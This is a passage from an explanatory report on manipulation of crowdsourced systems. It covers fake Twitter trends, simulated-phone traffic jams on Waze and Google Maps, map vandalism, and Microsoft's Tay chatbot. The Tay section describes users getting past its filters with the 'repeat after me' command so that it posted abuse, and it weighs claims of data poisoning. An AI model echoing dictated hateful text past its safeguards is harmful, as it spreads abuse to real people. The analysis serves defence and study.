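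The average effect was much smaller than in these striking cases. Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues studied 418 fake trends from Turkey and 75 political campaigns from India in *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023). They excluded the organisers' tweets and counted only tweets by people who did not follow anyone who had already used the hashtag, and so had probably found it on the trends list. Reaching the list raised the number of these tweets by 60% to 130% within five minutes, but that was only about one extra tweet a minute, and the effect soon faded.

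This may be an underestimate, because the method gives the list no credit if someone the user followed had already tweeted the hashtag. It also ignores people who read about a trend without tweeting, who may matter more to an advertiser or a political party. In India, people who found a hashtag through the list were also useful for spreading it further. About 40% of their followers had not encountered it before, compared with 20% of the followers of people who had found it through someone they followed.

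In the Indian campaigns, organisers from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party sent volunteers documents of ready-made tweets through WhatsApp groups. The volunteers posted the tweets from their own accounts at an agreed time, and 62 of the 75 hashtags trended nationally that day. Excluding deleted tweets would not have stopped these campaigns, because they did not rely on deletion.

### Suspensions without a repair

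Elmas and colleagues told Twitter about the flaw in July 2019 and again in June 2020, and gave it details of the accounts involved. Twitter acknowledged the problem both times, according to *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered*, a statement from the researchers' university, EPFL. The company declined to make changes after the first report and did not answer follow-up emails after the second. The attacks were still going on in February 2021.

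The researchers proposed accounting for deletions, for example by sharply lowering a trend's rank for each deleted tweet. But an opponent could exploit a heavy penalty by posting and deleting hundreds of tweets containing a genuine hashtag to push it off the list. Excluding deleted tweets from the count would avoid this problem. Operators would then have to leave their tweets up longer, giving account owners and other users more time to notice them.

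Twitter did suspend accounts. Elmas (2023), in *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, extended the data to 2022 and counted about 29,000 fake trends and 212,000 accounts. He found at least six mass purges after June 2018, including one around November 2021 in which more than 10,000 accounts stopped taking part. The share of fake trends in Turkey's daily top five fell after some purges but later recovered:

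| Period | Average share of fake trends |
|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | 47% |
| 2020 | 21% |
| January to November 2021 | 30% |
| March 2022 | 10% |
| November 2022 | 20% |

These figures are probably too low, because most rely on the 1% sample. Elmas couldn't tell how much of the 2020 decline was due to Twitter and how much to lower demand during the pandemic.

The operators quickly replaced the accounts they lost, often with ones that had existed for some time. Of the accounts still on the site in early 2023, 65% were more than a year old at their first known attack. Twitter doesn't seem to have singled out the most active attackers, since about 40% of the accounts had disappeared by early 2023, regardless of whether Elmas had detected them in one attack or more than 20.

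In February 2023, four months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, 200 accounts posted a Turkish phrase meaning "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" within the same minute. The phrase became the top trend in Turkey and reached eighth place worldwide. In early April, a month before Turkey's general election, fake trends still made up between 9% and 35% of the daily list.

### Trends on X in 2025 and 2026

It is unclear whether X has since fixed the flaw. X's *Trends Recommendations*, a help page that was online in June 2026, describes a program that discards posts from new accounts with few followers, counts the remaining mentions over several time spans and calculates a score. The page doesn't mention deleted posts. The program's filter would block new accounts with few followers, but not necessarily hijacked accounts or those that an operator has kept in reserve for a year.

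Personalisation may have done more to reduce the reach of a fake trend. By default, X now chooses trends partly by a user's interests, and an early stage of ranking weights similarity to those interests 50% more than the trend score. A betting site that reaches the national list may therefore not appear on every user's screen. But X still offers a list for each location that is the same for everyone.

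Personalisation gives manipulators another signal to fake. X continuously trains one of its ranking models on how users respond to trends, including which ones they click. Manipulators could in principle use hijacked accounts to click on a planted phrase and so train the model to show it to more people.

Researchers still recognise manipulation by the old pattern of synchronised posts followed by immediate deletion. *Attentional DoS* (2026) cites a 2025 study that used this pattern to distinguish coordinated campaigns from genuine trends. That doesn't show how common the attack is today, and there seems to be no count for 2025 or 2026 comparable to Elmas's.

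Large networks of fake accounts still exist. In August 2026 X said it had found one with 200,000 accounts, of which 200 had posted about AI data centres, according to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center sentiments*. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reported that a researcher at Clemson University had found no engagement with most of the bots X blamed. Accounts like these reach few people through ordinary posts, so their operators would benefit from a place on the trends list.

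X removes many fake accounts, but it may remove them too late, because an attack on the trends list needs its accounts for only a few minutes. In late 2025 a NATO research centre bought more than 100,000 fake likes, views and other interactions on seven platforms for about €252. PPC Land's *cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reported that four weeks later X had removed 82% of the fake accounts, more than any other platform except the Russian network VKontakte.

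## Crowdsourced traffic and maps

A navigation app learns about traffic from phones that report their location and speed, so drivers influence it just by driving. Some apps also accept reports of accidents and police cars, and some maps let the public edit streets and place names. People have falsified all three kinds of input by simulating cars, reporting nonexistent blockages and adding fake beaches to maps.

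### From phones to a red line

Google Maps and Waze, a navigation app that Google bought in 2013, collect regular GPS readings from phones and use them to calculate how fast the phones on each stretch of road are moving. According to NDTV, Google Maps colours a road red when there are many slow-moving phones on it. The app also uses these speeds to estimate journey times and reroutes drivers if a detour would be faster.

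Waze users can also report an accident, a closed road or a police car. Drivers approaching the spot see the report and can give thanks for it or answer "not there". Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, found that a report stayed on the map for about 30 minutes unless two users in a row answered "not there".

This team, based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also worked out how Waze combined conflicting speeds. They sent simulated cars along empty rural roads at night, some slow and some fast, and compared the speed that Waze displayed with the mix they had sent. Waze did not take a plain average. Its results fitted a formula that favours the larger group:

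displayed speed = (M × larger group's speed + m × average speed of all cars) / (M + m)

M is the number of cars in the larger group, and m is the number in the smaller group. On residential streets with a 25 mph limit, Waze showed a jam when the result fell below 15 mph.

Suppose that real drivers on such a street travel at 25 mph, and someone adds phones that move at 10 mph:

| Real cars | Slow phones | Plain average (mph) | Waze's formula (mph) | Jam shown? |
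|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20.0 | 23.3 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 16.0 | 12.4 | Yes |
| 60 | 3 | 24.3 | 25.0 | No |
| 60 | 61 | 17.4 | 13.7 | Yes |

Favouring the majority protects a busy street from a few odd readings, but on a quiet street three phones can be the majority. If the formula holds for larger numbers, the same manipulation on the busy street would take 61 phones. When no other Waze user was nearby, a single slow car was enough on all 18 roads where the team repeated the test, in five American states and British Columbia. Waze counts only drivers who have the app open, so it can also register a road as empty when other cars are on it.

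A fake jam disappeared after 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past, and within two to five minutes once the combined speed returned to normal. An attacker could keep the jam on the map by sending the slow cars round again. In one test, three slow cars did this for 50 minutes while two fast cars passed every ten minutes.

### The Technion's simulated jam

Two students at the Technion, an Israeli technical university, had already created a fake traffic jam on Waze in 2014 with the help of two advisers. *Exploiting Social Navigation*, by Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, describes how the team ran copies of the app on simulated Android phones and gave them false GPS positions. Creating accounts was easy because Waze did not verify email addresses.

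The students needed several attempts to make Waze show a traffic jam. They first parked their simulated drivers on a campus road, but Waze showed no congestion, perhaps because real users often start the app before they drive off. They then slowed the drivers in stages, to 15, 8 and then 2 km/h. That failed too, and the team concluded that Waze compared current speeds with earlier ones. Traffic on campus was always slow, so slow cars looked normal there.

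They therefore had the simulated cars drive at 70 km/h for 20 minutes before slowing down. Fifteen cars then produced a jam, and Waze began recommending a different route, which took four minutes instead of three. The attackers had supplied both the slow traffic and the normal traffic that Waze compared it with. This would be much harder on a road with a long record of real journeys. The Santa Barbara team later did not need to simulate normal traffic first. Waze may have changed its method by then, or may have had no speed limit on record for the campus road.

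Gravé-Lazi reported in *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams* that the jam lasted for hours. Since the jam outlasted the simulated cars by only about 20 minutes, they would have had to keep circling to sustain it that long. According to Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze"*, the advisers told Waze how the attack worked, and a vice president replied that the company was looking into ways to prevent it.

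### Ninety-nine phones in a handcart

Simon Weckert, an artist in Berlin, made Google Maps display heavy traffic by pulling a small red handcart with 99 second-hand phones through the city at walking pace, according to The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020). Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* reports that he got the idea when Google Maps showed the crowd at a May Day demonstration as a traffic jam.

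Weckert told a German newspaper that each phone had its own SIM card and was using Google Maps for navigation. According to Android Authority's summary of his account, the jam appeared only while the cart was moving along an otherwise empty street. It didn't show if he stopped, and if a vehicle drove past at normal speed, the map showed normal traffic again.

His project showed that a cart full of phones could register on Google Maps as a line of cars, without anyone breaking into Google's servers. It did not show that the same method would work on a busy road, and his own account suggests that it wouldn't. It also did not establish whether any driver took a detour because the street turned red on the map, or whether he needed as many as 99 phones.

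Under the formula inferred for Waze, one fast passing car could not have offset 99 slow phones, so Google Maps probably used a different rule, perhaps one that gave extra weight to fast phones. Such a rule would make sense, because a car can't drive at normal speed through a real jam, while slow phones may belong to pedestrians. The Santa Barbara team also found that its fake Waze jams did not appear on Google Maps, although its fake accident reports did.

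Google jokingly replied that it loved creative uses of its maps "via car or cart or camel". In a later interview with Android Authority, Weckert said the company had not contacted him directly.

### False reports by residents and police

Faking a report on Waze takes only a few taps. In 2016, drivers avoiding roadworks in Takoma Park, Maryland, began using Timothy Connor's street, adding several hundred cars an hour. *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze at war* (Hendrix, 2016) described how Connor became a "Waze impostor" to get rid of the traffic. According to the NZ Herald's version of the story, he had already complained to the city and put out two plastic figures warning drivers about children, but a car hit one and somebody stole the other.

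Connor then checked that Waze was sending drivers down his street and started reporting false problems there. Schneier (2016), in *Waze Data Poisoning*, quotes a passage from the story about other residents, who sometimes had several users report the same blockage to make it more believable. Waze said this could not work for long because it could tell whether a user was moving and it suspended people it suspected of tampering. A spokeswoman predicted that "the next 10 people" would report that a fake accident wasn't there.

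That correction depends on people driving past, so if a false report sent everyone another way, nobody would be there to contradict it. But ordinary reports may have had little influence on routes. Ben Sinai and colleagues found that Waze did not steer drivers away from reported obstacles, or even from a reported traffic jam, though drivers who saw the warning might still choose to avoid the road. They did not test reports of road closures because the risk to real drivers was too great.

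The evidence of manipulation by police is weaker. In 2015 a Miami television station claimed that hundreds of officers had downloaded Waze to fill it with misleading information. Naked Security's *Are Miami cops really flooding Waze with fake police sightings?* questioned the claim, and the number remains unconfirmed. The officers did have a motive. According to BGR, the president of the local police union told reporters that the app endangered police and the public. Waze replied that its police partners supported the feature for reporting police sightings because most people drive more carefully when they think an officer is nearby.

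Police may find it easier to remove true reports than to invent false ones. Motor1 traced the concern about removal to a 2014 Waze forum post in which a user asked the company to stop stationary vehicles from deleting reports of police. If two "not there" answers in a row were enough to delete a report, two officers in a parked car could have deleted the report of their own position.

### A thousand cars on one server

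The Technion's method needed a complete simulated phone for every car, and an ordinary laptop could run only about ten. The Santa Barbara team instead intercepted the messages between their own phone and Waze's servers and wrote a short program that sent the same messages. One server could then run 1,000 virtual cars using 2% of its processor. Another program registered 1,000 accounts in a day. Waze had introduced text-message verification, but the team could avoid it by using an older version of the app's interface.

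The researchers tested all 1,000 simulated cars on a remote Texas highway in the middle of the night, after checking that no Waze users were within miles. The cars drove at 15 mph for an hour. A jam appeared on Waze within five minutes and lasted for the rest of the test, even though all the cars used the same internet address.

The team could also use the virtual cars to track people. Waze displayed nearby users on its map, and the team's program could request the users in any area, whatever position it claimed to be in. Each reply contained at most 20 randomly chosen users, so the program repeated the request until its target appeared, then moved the search area to follow the target. Waze gave users a new identification number in each session, but it also revealed the second at which they had opened their account, which was enough to recognise them the next day.

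The researchers tested the tracking on their own device. Using 20 virtual cars, they captured 16 of the 18 positions the device sent during a 35-minute trip through Los Angeles, and 19 of 20 on a highway. The Technion team had collected about 200,000 records of some 30,000 real users over two months, with software that read the app's screen.

In April 2016 Waze released a version that reported users' positions only while they were driving and hid where their trips began and ended. Waze cited energy savings as the reason in its documentation. The researchers estimated that the update cut the location data from a typical user by a factor of nearly ten, but users could still be tracked while driving.

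### Phones that vouch for one another

Because software can send Waze any GPS position, the Santa Barbara team proposed having phones confirm that they had physically met. When two cars came close, Waze's server would tell one phone to open a Wi-Fi hotspot with a random name, and the other phone would detect the name and send it back to the server. A program on a distant computer could not detect the hotspot. In trials on a highway at about 65 mph, the exchange worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

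Each successful meeting would create a link between two accounts. The detection program starts from a few trusted places, such as the Wi-Fi networks of hotels, and spreads trust along the links, so little of it reaches a large group of fake cars. SumUp, the system for counting votes on Digg, used the same principle but relied on links that people made online. Here an attacker would have to drive around with a real phone to link to anyone else.

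The team tested detection only in a simulation, with 10,000 real users and usually 1,000 fake ones. They measured its accuracy as the chance that the program would trust a random real user more than a random fake one, so that guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 fake cars linked through one real phone | Above 0.98 |
| 1,000 fake cars linked through 500 real phones | About 0.5 |
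| 100 fake cars linked through one real phone | 0.99 |
| 50 fake cars linked through one real phone | 0.95 |
| 20 fake cars linked through one real phone | 0.90 |

The attacker would need hundreds of phones to hide 1,000 cars. But the simulation assumed that people meet according to a standard mathematical pattern, and the researchers warned that real cities might give different figures. The defence is also weakest against small groups, which are all an attacker needs on a quiet road. It might not have excluded Weckert's phones, since they were real and could have come near other users in the street. A rural driver who rarely passes another Waze user might look suspicious for having too few links.

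### The prankster Google had learned to trust

A fake jam clears within half an hour, but a false street or place name stays until somebody removes it. Google found such edits hard to check in Map Maker, a tool that let the public add roads, rivers and businesses to Google Maps. Reviewers approved a new user's first edits by hand, and users with a good record could then publish without review, according to TheJournal.ie's *A peeing droid has caused Google to suspend its map editing service* (2015).

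In April 2015 a trusted user of Google's Map Maker drew Android's robot mascot urinating on an Apple logo near Rawalpindi in Pakistan. Other false edits came to light over the following weeks. Google suspended community moderation and automatic approval, as The Next Web reported, and its staff began checking every edit themselves but couldn't keep up. The Map Maker team told users it was unfair to let them spend time on edits that would only join a rapidly growing backlog, according to a statement quoted by the International Business Times. The team disabled editing worldwide from May 12. Google admitted that its mixture of staff and trusted users had not been adequate, according to the BBC's *Google suspends Map Maker because of vandalism*.

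Trust weighting had kept the workload manageable, but it also let people build trust with honest edits and then use it to make a false one. Removing it prevented this but also stopped everyone else's work.

### How New York got an antisemitic name

OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, publishes every edit immediately. Volunteers check one another's changes and undo vandalism afterwards. On August 10, 2018, a user renamed New York City "Jewtropolis" and gave several landmarks names taken from neo-Nazi memes, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018). Volunteers removed the changes within two hours and blocked the user, according to OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018).

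The name reappeared on August 30 in Snapchat and other apps that used maps from Mapbox, which combined OpenStreetMap with more than 130 other data sources and checked changes before publishing them. Its chief executive, Gundersen, wrote in *Zero tolerance for hate speech* that the software had flagged and quarantined the edit, but that a human reviewer approved it by mistake. Mapbox had blocked all the vandal's other edits. This one stayed live for four hours, and apps using Mapbox's software had more than 420 million monthly users at the time, according to VentureBeat.

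The software had marked the edit as significant because it affected a major city, but it had not treated the word "Jew" as an additional risk because many legitimate labels contain it. The volume of work may also have contributed, since a reviewer who correctly approves almost every change can easily approve a bad one by mistake. Mapbox reviewed about 70,000 changes on an average day and blocked about 50 incidents of vandalism, or one for every 1,400 changes. Gundersen announced that the company would add further reviews so that one person's error could no longer put a bad label on the map.

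Another check might have taken less work. OpenStreetMap had deleted the label almost three weeks before it went live, so Mapbox could have caught it by comparing each flagged edit with the current OpenStreetMap data just before publication. Twitter's trending list had a similar flaw, because it counted tweets that users had already deleted.

### What automated detection can do

Software can reduce the number of edits that people have to inspect, but vandalism is so rare that even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Mapbox's slides for *Can we validate every change on OSM* (2018), a talk at OpenStreetMap's annual State of the Map conference, put vandalism at 0.2% of changes. At that rate, 70,000 changes would include 140 malicious ones. A detector that found 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless changes would raise 126 correct alarms and about 700 false ones. Reviewers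 would have far less to read, but about five out of six flagged edits would be harmless.

Mapbox's program checked labels for profanity in 100 languages and estimated how likely each was to be a place name. The neural network in *OVID* (Tempelmeier and Demidova, 2022) uses more information: the edit itself, the user who made it and the group of changes it belongs to. This could help it detect false labels that contain no swear words. In tests on real vandalism from OpenStreetMap's history, it beat earlier methods by 4.7 percentage points on F1, a score that combines the share of vandalism a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. However, because the tests relied on known vandalism, they couldn't include false edits that nobody had noticed.

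### Fake beaches for Pokémon

Plausible false edits are harder to notice than insults. Players of Pokémon Go, a mobile game in which people catch virtual creatures at real locations, had a reason to make such edits. The game's developer, Niantic, used OpenStreetMap data, and players realised that parks and other mapped features affected which creatures appeared. Some began adding features near their homes. *Pokemon Go trash* (BushmanK, 2017) lists early examples, including a fake park in North Carolina that its creator had named "not an actual park". Another OpenStreetMap user had sent the creator a welcome message for the contribution.

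Juhász, Novack and colleagues (2020), in *Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games*, identified 2,058 sets of harmful edits connected with the game between June 2016 and December 2019. The edits came from 815 users, about two and a half sets each, while only 174 users made the repairs, averaging eight each. Juhász and colleagues describe the vandalism as sporadic and the repairs as the persistent effort of a dedicated group, which fixed most cases within a day and became faster over time. Those figures would omit fake parks that nobody recognised, so they probably overstate how well the defence worked.

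The game also brought OpenStreetMap new contributors who mapped real buildings and roads, so banning players would have meant losing useful mappers. But the false edits continued. According to 404 Media, mappers noticed in April 2024 that two users in Italy were marking beaches where none existed, apparently to attract Wiglett, a Pokémon that appears only on beaches.

In the forum thread *Beware of fake beaches (Pokémon Go)*, one mapper who had himself joined because of the game argued that these players would soon lose interest, because Niantic updated its maps only about once a year. The delay gives volunteers months to remove a fake beach before it can affect the game, and most players won't wait that long for a reward. But if Niantic copied the map in the few hours before anybody noticed the beach, the beach could stay in the game until the next update, long after volunteers had deleted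 it from OpenStreetMap.

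## Microsoft's Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that answered people on Twitter, on March 23, 2016. Tay posted its replies immediately, whereas volunteers usually had months to remove a fake beach before it could reach Pokémon Go. Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after its release, after it had tweeted praise for Hitler and abuse of women and minorities. Many of its worst tweets were copies of what a user had just typed, and there is little evidence that it learned anything from the people who attacked it, although it has since become the standard example of users corrupting an AI system.

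### What Microsoft promised

Tay imitated the way Americans aged 18 to 24 write online. People could talk to it on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. According to the project's website, as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, its main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Staff, including improvisational comedians, wrote further material. On launch day, Vanian (2016) noted in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* that Microsoft had not disclosed what kind of AI it had used.

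"The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," Microsoft wrote on the website. In the rest of the sentence, which Snopes (2016) reproduced but many reports left out, Microsoft promised each user a more personalised experience. CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported that Tay would track a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status. Microsoft also reserved the right to keep anonymised conversations for up to a year to improve the service, according to a copy of the text on Product Hunt.

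None of this required Tay to use one person's words in a conversation with somebody else. A chatbot that remembers a user's favourite food seems smarter only to that user, and Microsoft could have used the stored conversations later for batch retraining. The slogan is therefore weak evidence that Tay was learning live from everyone.

With Tay, Microsoft hoped to repeat the success of XiaoIce, a chatbot it had launched in China in 2014. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that some 40 million people were using XiaoIce, and that the company wanted to see whether a similar chatbot would do as well in a "radically different cultural environment". The Chinese government censors social media, which may have protected XiaoIce from some of the messages that Tay received.

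Lee also said that Microsoft had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. He said the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a positive experience, which is a different goal from finding out what a hostile user could make it post. However, he maintained that the company had prepared for many types of abuse.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

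The two most detailed timelines of the day seem to use different time zones. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI* dates the first thread about Tay on 4chan to about 2 p.m. Eastern time. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science who investigated the incident on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016), gives 11 a.m. for the first thread, so his times are probably Pacific. Converted to Eastern time, the day went roughly as follows:

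| Eastern time | Event | Hours since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 8:14 a.m. | Tay posts its first tweet | 0 |
| About 2 p.m. | 4chan users start a thread about Tay | 6 |
| About 7:50 p.m. | A Twitter user discovers the "repeat after me" command | 11½ |
| About 7:55 p.m. | Someone posts instructions on 4chan | 11½ |
| Just after midnight | Tay signs off | 16 |

The thread was on /pol/, a 4chan board whose users enjoyed provoking people who held mainstream views. It drew 315 replies, and participants posted screenshots of their conversations with Tay. They sent it messages about Hitler and about Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in video gaming that had led to the harassment of several women. According to Exploring Possibility Space, they tried things more or less at random and did not seem to know how Tay worked. For nearly six hours they got responses from Tay that amused them, but Thomas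 saw no sign that they had changed how it behaved.

The command worked every time. Word of it spread on 4chan and a similar board, 8chan, and other Twitter users joined in when they saw the results, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. About four hours later, Tay tweeted that it needed sleep and stopped replying. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets.

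The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) put Tay's total at more than 96,000 tweets, an average of about 100 a minute. No contemporary report included a count of the offensive ones.

Tay came back briefly on March 30. Know Your Meme reports that it sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of them repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest". It also tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, according to *Incident 6* in the AI Incident Database, which summarizes The Guardian's report. Thomas speculated in a blog post that somebody had hacked the account, but Microsoft said it had reactivated Tay by mistake. The company took Tay offline again and later that year released a more cautious successor, Zo.

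### "Repeat after me"

The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer described the command in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). When a user typed "repeat after me", Tay answered that it would do its best, then posted whatever the user typed next. BuzzFeed News showed that this could bypass Tay's other behaviour. When one user tried to get an anti-Semitic remark out of Tay, it replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then gave the command and dictated the remark.

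A program can do this without learning, since it only has to recognise the command and copy the next message into its reply, without storing either afterwards. There was also no aggregation rule, because each tweet depended on only one person's input. Google bombers needed dozens of websites and the Turkish trend sellers needed hundreds of accounts, but one user could make Tay post a slur with one message. The coordination on 4chan increased the number of abusive tweets by spreading the instructions, but each message would have worked without the others.

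Many people who saw Tay's messages could not tell that they were responses to a command. Ottenheimer wrote that attackers took screenshots of Tay's last message without the command that came before it. He compared this to recording your own voice, playing it back and pointing at the tape recorder as if it were alive. News organisations then reprinted the screenshots.

It is unclear why the command existed. BuzzFeed News described it as a game, like another feature that let Tay draw a circle around a face in a photo and add a caption. Thomas guessed that Microsoft's programmers had used the command for testing and forgotten to remove it.

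In a second post, Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas traced the command to ALICE, a free chatbot program. Each ALICE rule pairs a pattern to look for in a user's message with a template for the reply. Thomas found an online copy of the rules, based on a 2001 version, with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". He inferred that Tay used ALICE's rules or similar ones.

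His own evidence fits this poorly. "Repeat after me" worked on Tay, but in the copy he found, the reply to that phrase told the user to stop playing word games. When he tried it on a public version of ALICE, the program answered with three dots. ALICE returned the user's words only when he used "repeat this". The rules do show that chatbots with an echo command had existed for years, so Microsoft's developers could have known about the idea. Ottenheimer went much further and called Thomas's work "scientific proof" that nobody had compromised Tay's AI.

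### Did Tay learn from the trolls?

Accounts of Tay usually say that it did more than repeat what users dictated. Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) states that Tay at first repeated what trolls told it but soon made offensive remarks without goading. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) likewise claims that Tay had "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted.

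Thomas at first believed this too. He wrote that dictated phrases had entered Tay's language system and become material for later replies. Because Tay used online learning, he reasoned, every further conversation containing those phrases would have reinforced them. He then looked for examples, found no evidence that Tay later reused dictated text, and updated the post to say that he now thought this was wrong. Tay seemed to have repeated the words only when a user gave the command.

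His search was limited because he had no access to Tay's code or logs and Microsoft was deleting tweets. Ottenheimer reached a similar conclusion from what he described as tens of thousands of tweets. He wrote that offensive remarks were "almost always" dictation, but he gave no count and published only a small, non-random sample. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and concluded more cautiously that "many" of the nastiest were copies.

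At least one well-known tweet was not a copy. During an unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Thomas found the conversation in Google's stored copy of the page and confirmed that no command came before the reply.

IEEE Spectrum uses this tweet as its example of what the trolls had taught Tay, but nobody has produced an earlier message to Tay that linked Hitler with atheism or Gervais with totalitarianism. Thomas thought the sentence looked like ordinary machine-written text, in which a program fills a familiar sentence pattern with words that often occur together. He suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that Gervais had learned religion from Jesus, "the inventor of Christianity". People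 had argued online about Hitler and atheism for years, so the association could easily have been in the public data that Microsoft collected before the launch.

Another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* recounts that Tay answered, "It was made up", followed by an emoji of clapping hands. Trolls on 4chan had been sending Tay messages about Hitler, so one of them may have supplied the idea. Holocaust denial could also have been in the original data and remained after Microsoft cleaned it. Or "it was made up" may have been a stock answer to any question about whether something had happened. Someone could have tested this by asking Tay about the moon landing, but none of the reports mentions such a test.

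An offensive reply to a stranger can come from what other users have taught the chatbot or from data collected before its release. Asking Tay the same questions from a fresh account would not have shown which, because the user who asked about Gervais was already in effect a stranger with a fresh conversation. To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask the same questions before and after the trolling, or find the source of the reply in the logs. Thomas quotes an anonymous developer who found the source in another chatbot's logs and blamed one "particularly vitriolic" user for its racism. The story is impossible to verify, but it describes the kind of evidence that is missing for Tay.

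Tay's other unprompted remarks were inconsistent, so they don't suggest that it had adopted the trolls' views. The Verge found that within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" but also tweeted "i love feminism now". Its remarks about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, were just as mixed. A steady stream of hostile training messages should have moved its replies in one direction. The mixture looks more like the output of a program that assembled replies from text by many different people.

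Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay recorded, sliced up and reassembled strings of words, including words from its users. He wrote that this hardly deserved to be called learning. He did not explain how he knew that Tay reused its users' words. If he was right, Tay was closer to a store of past text than to a model whose parameters changed as it talked, but users could still have planted phrases in it for strangers to see.

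Dictation therefore accounts for many, and probably most, of the worst tweets. Learning from users may account for some of the rest, but the data from before the launch explains them equally well. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for the US government treats Tay as a case of data poisoning through continuous updates. Nobody outside Microsoft has shown that this happened, though it is possible.

### What Microsoft admitted

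Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. Its first statement, on March 24, called Tay a machine learning project and said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". This supported the view that users had taught Tay to be offensive. According to WBOI (2016), a spokesperson described to BuzzFeed News the same day a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", which sounds more like abuse of the echo command.

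Lee's post on March 25 blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He wrote that Microsoft had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and that it took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He did not describe the vulnerability or mention the command. Fortune (2016) and The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) both noted that he had not explained the oversight.

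The word "vulnerability" fits an echo command better than it fits learning from users, which Microsoft had advertised as Tay's purpose. But a company might also use the word for a learning system that accepted too much from too few people. Microsoft may have had a good reason to withhold details at first, because it was still repairing Tay and hoped to bring it back. By withholding them, it also left in place the more flattering story that the public had corrupted an advanced AI.

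### The design choices that mattered

The echo command was the most direct mistake, and it had a recent precedent. In 2015 Coca-Cola launched a bot that retweeted messages from fans, and the website Gawker got it to retweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*).

Tay posted publicly on Twitter, under an account known to be Microsoft's. This gave trolls an audience and let them insult other people through Tay. In a private chat, Tay's repeating a user's words would have done little harm, since only that user would have seen them. One user prompted Tay to post an insult about Zoë Quinn, a game developer already frequently targeted by Gamergate supporters. Hammond suggested that Tay should name the source of any newly learned "fact" in its public tweets. If Tay had also done this for remarks that users dictated, the insult would have been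 attributed to the user who wrote it.

Tay also posted its replies without delay or review. Azeem Azhar, a technology analyst, argued that Microsoft could have moderated Tay by hand for the first few days, even if that slowed it down. At 100 tweets a minute and ten seconds per tweet, this would have taken about 17 people working without a break. Microsoft could have afforded that for that long, or limited the number of users until it trusted the software.

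Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity. Tay also gave safe stock answers to questions about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014, and eventually to questions about Gamergate. The Washington Post found an early tweet in which Tay seemed to support Gamergate, followed by several almost identical ones condemning it, and thought that staff had stepped in during the day. But Microsoft had not blocked "Hitler" or "genocide". Tay first avoided the anti-Semitic remark and then repeated it, which suggests that the filters did not check dictated text. A filter on outgoing tweets would have covered both cases.

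Microsoft's user studies had involved people it recruited, but anyone with a Twitter account could use Tay as much as they liked. The most persistent users on Twitter were those with the strongest motive to misuse it.

Critics proposed several remedies within days, but these would have stopped different tweets:

| Safeguard | Dictated abuse | Gervais reply | Holocaust reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the echo command | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
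| Block outgoing tweets that contain listed words | Stopped if the words are on the list | Stopped if "Hitler" is on the list | Not stopped |
| Keep newly learned material out of public tweets | Not stopped | Stopped only if users had supplied it | Stopped only if users had supplied it |
| Have a person review each tweet | Stopped | Probably stopped | Stopped if the reviewer also sees the question |

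The Holocaust reply is the hardest for software to catch, because "It was made up" is offensive only as an answer to a question about the Holocaust. A list of forbidden words would also miss the picture of Hitler that users sent Tay to caption, because such a list checks only text.

### Trolls or designers?

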